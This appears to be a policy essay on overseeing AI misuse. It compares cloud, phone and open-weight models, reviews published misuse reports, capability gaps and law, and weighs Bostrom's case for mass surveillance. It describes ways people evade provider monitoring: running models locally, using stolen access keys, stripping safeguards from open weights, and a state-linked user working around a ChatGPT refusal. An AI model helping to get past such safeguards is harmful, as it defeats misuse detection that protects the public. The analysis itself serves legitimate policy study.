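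### What the company behind a cloud model can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of requests and answers, search them for misuse, and ban accounts. It can give the records to police who have a warrant. It can also change the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates misuse. When detection software, staff or outside tips point to suspicious activity, investigators review what the user did, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker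 risk model* (2026).

AI companies' monitoring of how their models are used catches some people who are spying for governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacking group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to help attack more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It linked its own devices to people's WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk. End-to-end encryption didn't protect the victims, because WhatsApp treated the group's devices as the victims' own. Other cases in the report involved spyware sellers and systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

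Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It could do so only because the requests had passed through its servers. Its logs cover only its own models, and an attacker can hide behind someone else's account. One criminal group used a stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches.

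### Which of these powers survive

A device maker that ships a locked model keeps some control over it through software updates, but the developer of an open-weight model keeps almost none once people have downloaded it.

| Power | Cloud model | Locked model on a phone | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of requests | Yes | Only if the phone sends them | No |
| Detect misuse | Yes | The phone can check, but the maker learns nothing unless the phone reports | No |
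| Ban a user | Yes | The maker could turn the feature off for an account | No |
| Answer a warrant | Yes, with whatever it has kept | No, so police need the phone | No, so police need the computer |
| Correct the model | At once | Through an update | Only by releasing a new version, while old copies keep working |
| Withdraw the model | At once | Through an update | No |

To detect misuse of a locked model, the device maker would have to make the phone check its owner's requests and report suspicious ones. This would be client-side scanning of what people ask an AI, with the same problems as scanning their messages. A less intrusive option is to collect only noisy totals, as Google already does for some AI features on phones. The maker could use these totals to see that a kind of misuse was becoming common, but not to identify which users to ban.

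A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use, control access or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. People can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

A model is easier to oversee on someone else's server than on the user's own device. The larger open-weight models don't fit on ordinary computers. One recent Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters and would take up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Many people who want to use such a model have to rent machines, and the rental company can close their accounts, though it may not look at what they run.

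In *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys tried to measure some of this activity from outside. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for local models. By default, only the computer's own user can reach Ollama, but some owners open it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers with Ollama exposed this way in 130 countries. About a third belonged to large cloud companies, and another third were on home or telecoms networks. They couldn't classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the computers, depending on the method.

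The scan did not measure the number of local AI users. It missed anyone who kept the default setting. More than a third of the computers it found appeared only once, while 13 percent of them produced about three quarters of the sightings. The scan recorded which models the computers offered, but not what their owners used them for.

### A police operation that didn't need ChatGPT

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) commented on an OpenAI report about malicious users. He predicted in June 2025 that such people would be running their models locally by the following year, "and we won't have this kind of visibility".

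He was partly right. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

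The user's other documents described an effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user kept using ChatGPT to edit the documents.

A company's refusal can therefore inconvenience a state without stopping it. Open-weight models can protect people from governments by letting a dissident ask questions that no company records, but they also let the police analyse information about dissidents without involving a company that might refuse or publish a report. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed anyway. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no views, and according to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. They could do this regardless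 of which model had written the posts.

But state hackers were still using Claude in 2026, long after capable open-weight models had become available. Anthropic does not say why. Convenience may be part of the reason, and the best cloud models were also more capable than any they could have downloaded.

### How far local models are behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on this index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had been around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

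Other tests give different estimates of the lag. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it comes from fewer tests.

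Those models mostly need several expensive chips. The newest direct measurement for a single gaming graphics card is from August 2025, when Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on a card costing under $2,500 with earlier frontier models on four measures. The small models matched the frontier models' scores 6 to 12 months later. Epoch cautions that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be longer.

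Epoch's 2026 data allow a rough update. Alibaba's hosted version of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the index. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 18 gigabytes and so fit on the same card. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Its score is uncertain enough to change that gap by several months.

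Phones are further behind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (August 2026) tested models that fit in 8 gigabytes of memory, compressed as they would be on a phone. Its five tests covered following instructions, using tools, factual knowledge, mathematics and science, and it measured speed on an iPhone 17 Pro. It left out the tests that companies use for their best models, because small models rarely finish long tasks and score close to zero.

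One of the five tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, also appears in Epoch's older data, which shows when earlier models reached the same scores. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter phone model, got 67 percent, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed in December 2024. The best phone result was 79 percent, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. On this test, phone models in August 2026 were therefore 18 to 20 months behind those two models.

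| Where the model runs | Measured gap | Method and date |
|---|---|---|
| Any hardware, open weights | 4 months | Epoch AI's index of many tests, May 2026 |
| Any hardware, open weights, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | AISI's short tasks and simulated attack, July 2026 |
| One gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI's comparison on four measures, August 2025 |
| A phone | 18 to 20 months | Scores on one science test, August 2026 |

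The last row makes phones look more capable than they are. A phone can now answer hard exam questions, but it can't carry out a long cyberattack. Of the models run on the iPhone, the one best at recalling facts got only 15 percent of such questions right. Artificial Analysis also calculated that limiting the phone to one minute per answer would cut Nanbeige's average score from 63 to 18, because most of its reasoning would not finish.

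For misuse, though, what the models can do matters more than the size of the gap. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open-weight model that fit on a high-end laptop scored 10 on Artificial Analysis' index in May 2024 and at least 46 two years later. If the gap stays at four months, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available for download four months later. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent that nobody monitors.

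Open-weight models may not keep up with closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. At the usual lag, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models.

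### Where the law still reaches

Laws can still apply to a developer before it releases a model, wherever people later run it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the paperwork.

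California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These thresholds miss many of the open-weight models that matter most. Epoch's data include training estimates for eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Training each one took an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. The revenue test may miss their developers too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025.

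Epoch gives no estimate of training compute for some newer open-weight models, and those may be above the EU threshold. Even if they are, a regulator would have trouble enforcing its rules against a developer in another country that gives its model away. A fine could discourage the developer from releasing another model, but it wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Choosing what data to train a model on has a more lasting effect than most safeguards. If a developer leaves out detailed material on making dangerous pathogens, for instance, the model contains less of that information. This works less well for hacking, because programmers need the same knowledge to repair software that attackers use against it.

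Governments can also restrict the computing power needed for training. A gaming card performing 100 trillion calculations a second would take more than 1,800 years to train the largest of Epoch's eight models, so developers need large data centres, which are hard to hide. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls affect which models exist in future, but they do little to limit the use of finished models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

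SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which responsibility for how people use the models is spread over thousands of homes and offices, while the models come from a few developers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families under every counting method the researchers used. A government that wants to influence local AI can therefore regulate a few developers before a model is released, but would have to deal with far more users afterwards.

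### The case for open weights and the case for restricting them

Supporters of open weights value the same features that prevent oversight. AISI, despite its concerns, lists many of the benefits. People can run the models privately and adapt them, and no data goes back to the developer. Researchers can examine the weights to study safety. The developer can't change or withdraw copies people already have.

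That last benefit addresses some of Veale's worries about device makers. Apple's AI in China will reportedly depend on a local company's models or filters, which a later update could change. Nobody can remotely update an open-weight model that its owner keeps offline. Its developer may still have trained it to avoid certain subjects, but the owner can at least test it and choose another.

Some supporters also suspect the motives behind calls for restriction. In July 2026 Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). In his view, their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitor. He may well be right, but a warning that serves a company's commercial interests can still be correct.

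The case for restricting open-weight releases is that nobody can undo them. If a cloud model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it that day. AISI writes that open weights create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it applies this only to models with dangerous capabilities, and it wants to combine several ways of reducing the risk.

For most models that run on phones, the supporters seem to have the better argument. A model that summarises messages but can't finish a long task adds little to what a criminal can already do. The case for restriction is much stronger for the largest models, which the fewest people run at home.

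### Would dangerous AI lead to monitoring of individuals?

If governments can't control a dangerous model after its release, they might try to watch the people who use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

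One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but he imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people would, and punishing them afterwards wouldn't help. He concludes that such a society could survive only by preventing these acts, which might require watching everyone.

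Bostrom sketches a system of worldwide monitoring in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software examines the recordings, and officials look at anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. In his version the recordings go to the cloud. On-device AI could do most of the analysis locally, which would make the system even cheaper. Bostrom does not recommend building it now, and he recognises that a government could abuse it.

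The argument needs four premises to apply to local AI. First, a model that many people can run must make mass destruction easy. Bostrom means destruction on the scale of killing 15 percent of humanity, and the hacking that AISI tested falls far short of that. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32, even though the network had no active defenders. A biological weapon could come closer to Bostrom's scale. Anthropic's September report lists biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the harms the company disrupted, but those users relied on a cloud model that it could cut off. AISI's comparison covered only hacking, so it can't show how much an open-weight model would help someone make a biological weapon. Models are also improving quickly, so their current limits are weak evidence about their limits in 2030.

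Second, somebody must want to use it that way. This is the easiest premise to accept, because large numbers make rare motives matter. If *N* people have the ability and each has a chance *q* of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each person able to cause harm with a model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 0.1 percent when 1,000 people have the ability and 63 percent when a million do. Limiting the spread of a dangerous model therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if some people still get it.

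The third premise is that nothing short of watching everyone would stop attackers. But a model that explains how to make a weapon doesn't supply the materials, so governments can watch the sellers of those materials instead. Software makers can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Governments can also stop developers from releasing a model, which would mean watching a few companies instead of billions of people. Bostrom lists restricting technology as a possible response, though he doubts it would work for long. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to support some limits on the most dangerous releases, since those limits would weaken the case for watching everyone later.

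Finally, monitoring would have to work. A scanner on every phone would cover only the weakest models, because those are the ones phones run. Someone planning a serious attack could run a stronger model on an offline computer without the scanner. To prevent that, a state would have to control every computer capable of running the model, along with the software on it. That goes far beyond anything Europe or Britain has proposed.

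False alarms would also be a problem, as in any search for something rare. With five attackers among 50 million people, a scanner that flagged one innocent person in a thousand would give the police the names of about 50,000 innocent people. Bostrom could reply that 50,000 investigations are justified if they save a civilisation, and he would be right if the danger were that great. The disagreement is about how likely such a danger is, and whether the state doing the monitoring might become a greater danger.

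A government might introduce monitoring even if these premises were false. After a deadly attack involving a local model, politicians would be under pressure to do something visible, and scanning phones might be easier than recalling a model that thousands of people had copied. Bostrom's argument is more convincing as a prediction about politics than as a justification for monitoring.

AISI and SentinelLABS both worry about losing oversight, but neither proposes monitoring what people do with AI on their own devices. AISI proposes better training, safeguards, audits and access controls, and it urges organisations to strengthen their defences. SentinelLABS wants developers to track problems after release and coordinate their response to misuse. It also wants the owners of exposed computers to secure them, which would protect those owners and leave outsiders even less to see.
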